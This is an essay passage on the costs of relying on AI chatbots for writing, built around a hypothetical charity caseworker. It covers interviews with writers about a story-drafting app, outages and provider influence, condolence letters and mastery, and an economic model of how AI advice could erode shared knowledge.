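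### Writing as a way of thinking

Suppose Ruth tries to write a paragraph explaining why the night shelter needs a second caseworker and finds that she can't. The real problem may be that the first caseworker spends half the week on paperwork. Trying to write the paragraph has shown her a gap in her reasoning. If she had asked ChatGPT to write it, it might have filled the gap with a plausible reason, and she might never have noticed. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* places the risk in letting AI choose the direction, structure and argument while the student makes surface edits.

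Some working writers share this worry. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) studied a Google DeepMind app that plans and drafts stories, through interviews and writing sessions with 42 writers, producers, academics and other experts. One participant said people only get better at certain writing skills by doing them. Another was glad the app had not existed when they were a child, because they would have relied on it too much. A third asked whether such tools teach people to become "prompt writers rather than actual writer writers".

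Other participants were more hopeful. One called the app "incredible for schools", and another said that following a plot in it had led to new ideas about structure. A participant who teaches story structure saw it as an interesting teaching tool, but doubted that students who used it by default would learn to work things out themselves. One participant wanted teachers to be able to hide parts of the app so that students did more of the work, while a few preferred to leave that choice to the students.

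These are informed opinions, and many participants teach or write for a living. But Mirowski and colleagues recruited the participants through personal networks, and the writing sessions included only 90 minutes for introducing and trying the app. Nobody tested whether the app changed how well they wrote.

Conversation can also expose a gap in an argument. A colleague who asked Ruth "Why a second caseworker?" would have exposed hers, and so could a chatbot that she had told to question her. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates prefers conversation to writing and complains that written words give the same answer whatever one asks them, a fault chatbots don't share. So the reply is a much stronger objection to letting a chatbot write before one has thought than to using one to think.

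This would still be a problem with better models. However good the application is, Ruth needs to have worked out her reasons before the funder calls with a question.

### Outages, prices and the provider's choices

A chatbot might also be unavailable on the night of a deadline, or become too expensive for a small charity. The extended-mind theory is most persuasive when a tool is reliably available. The accountants described earlier only found out what they had forgotten when they lost their software.

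A provider can also change how its model writes. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that technology companies effectively monopolize generative AI and so have power over how people understand the world. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with a language model affected people's opinions. If a provider made its model favour one view of homelessness, Ruth might argue for that view without having chosen it.

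Ruth can protect herself against some of this. She could switch to another provider, or her charity could use a model that anyone may download, though running a large one takes expensive hardware. She could also write one application a year without a chatbot, so that she can still do it if the chatbot is unavailable. Cash and colleagues list this kind of refresher practice among the open questions, including how often people would need it.

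People's access to language models depends on companies, competition and law, as well as on how good the models are. Losing access may even do more harm as models improve, because people will probably hand over more work to a better model.

### Apologies, condolences and mastery

Some messages matter partly because of who wrote them. A letter of condolence shows a widow that a friend took time to think about her husband. A letter written by a chatbot doesn't show this, even if it is moving. People feel less heard once they learn that a message came from AI. Similarly, one Fabula participant found it odd to ask a language model to write fiction meant to move other people.

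This reply still holds as models improve, because a beautiful letter becomes weaker evidence that the sender took any trouble. But the reply is a reason to write such letters oneself, not to write them well. A widow may value three clumsy sentences, which a friend whose writing has deteriorated can still manage. A letter also keeps its value if a friend with dyslexia had a chatbot correct the spelling.

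Chalkidis and Søgaard list three losses from overreliance: agency over one's skills, the ability to use them without AI, and the meaning people find in mastering them. Constant access to a chatbot addresses only the second. One Fabula participant feared a loss of agency, with the writer becoming "just a sort of arbiter of what is good or bad". Other participants still felt the work was theirs after editing it extensively.

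The studies that Chalkidis and Søgaard review mostly measured performance, knowledge or critical thinking, so the claim that people lose meaning rests mainly on argument. Nor is that loss inevitable. People still play chess although computers beat them, and Ruth can go on writing because she enjoys doing it well. But Daniel, her new colleague, may never practise enough to find out whether he would enjoy it.

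### When private savings shrink shared knowledge

These replies all concern Ruth's own losses. Acemoglu and colleagues, economists and engineers at MIT, argue that using AI could leave everyone worse off even if each person benefits at the time.

Suppose Ruth works out why a funder rejected her application, then tells other local charities at a monthly meeting. The work she did for her own application helps them too. If ChatGPT fixes the application for her, she has nothing to tell them. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, good decisions need both general knowledge, which people share, and knowledge of one's own situation. A person's effort produces some of each. When AI gives people advice about their own situations, they make less effort and add less to the shared knowledge.

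Kallel and El Louadi give a simplified version:

next year's stock = (1 − δ) × this year's stock + λ × effort

Here δ is the share of knowledge that goes out of date each year, and λ is how much knowledge each unit of effort adds. If a tenth of the charities' useful tips expire each year and members add eight new ones, the total settles at 80, where gains and losses balance. If chatbots halve the members' effort, the total gradually falls to 40. With less shared knowledge to build on, members get less out of their effort, so they may cut back again.

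Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort. In the full model, the cost of effort *e* is *e*^α / α. People work until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, which gives:

effort = reward^(1 / (α − 1))

Shared knowledge has a tipping point, below which it dwindles to nothing, only if α is less than 1.25. Effort is then proportional to the reward for extra effort raised to a power above 4, so a 10% fall in that reward cuts effort by more than a third (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). If people respond less sharply to the reward, there is no tipping point, though knowledge still shrinks as AI advice becomes more accurate.

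In either case, Acemoglu and colleagues find that very accurate advice leaves people worse off in the long run than moderately accurate advice. They also find that better sharing of what people learn always helps. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), an MIT summary of the work, gives professions with mandatory training as an example of where AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it.

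This is the one reply that gets stronger as models improve, at least while AI only gives advice. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that makes discoveries itself, as it can in mathematics, where a computer can check the results. In that case, shared knowledge never falls to zero. But they assume that the amount AI discovers is fixed and doesn't depend on how accurate its advice is. In practice, models are getting better at both discovery and advice, so the net effect could go either way.

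The main evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved these discussions to private chats and company wikis, so the amount of knowledge may not have shrunk even if less of it is visible. They also note that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate how sharply people reduce their effort, although the prediction of collapse depends on it.

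Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to the model's assumptions that everyone is alike and that generations never overlap. Generations do overlap in Ruth's office, and she may keep explaining funders to Daniel over lunch, regardless of what ChatGPT can tell him.
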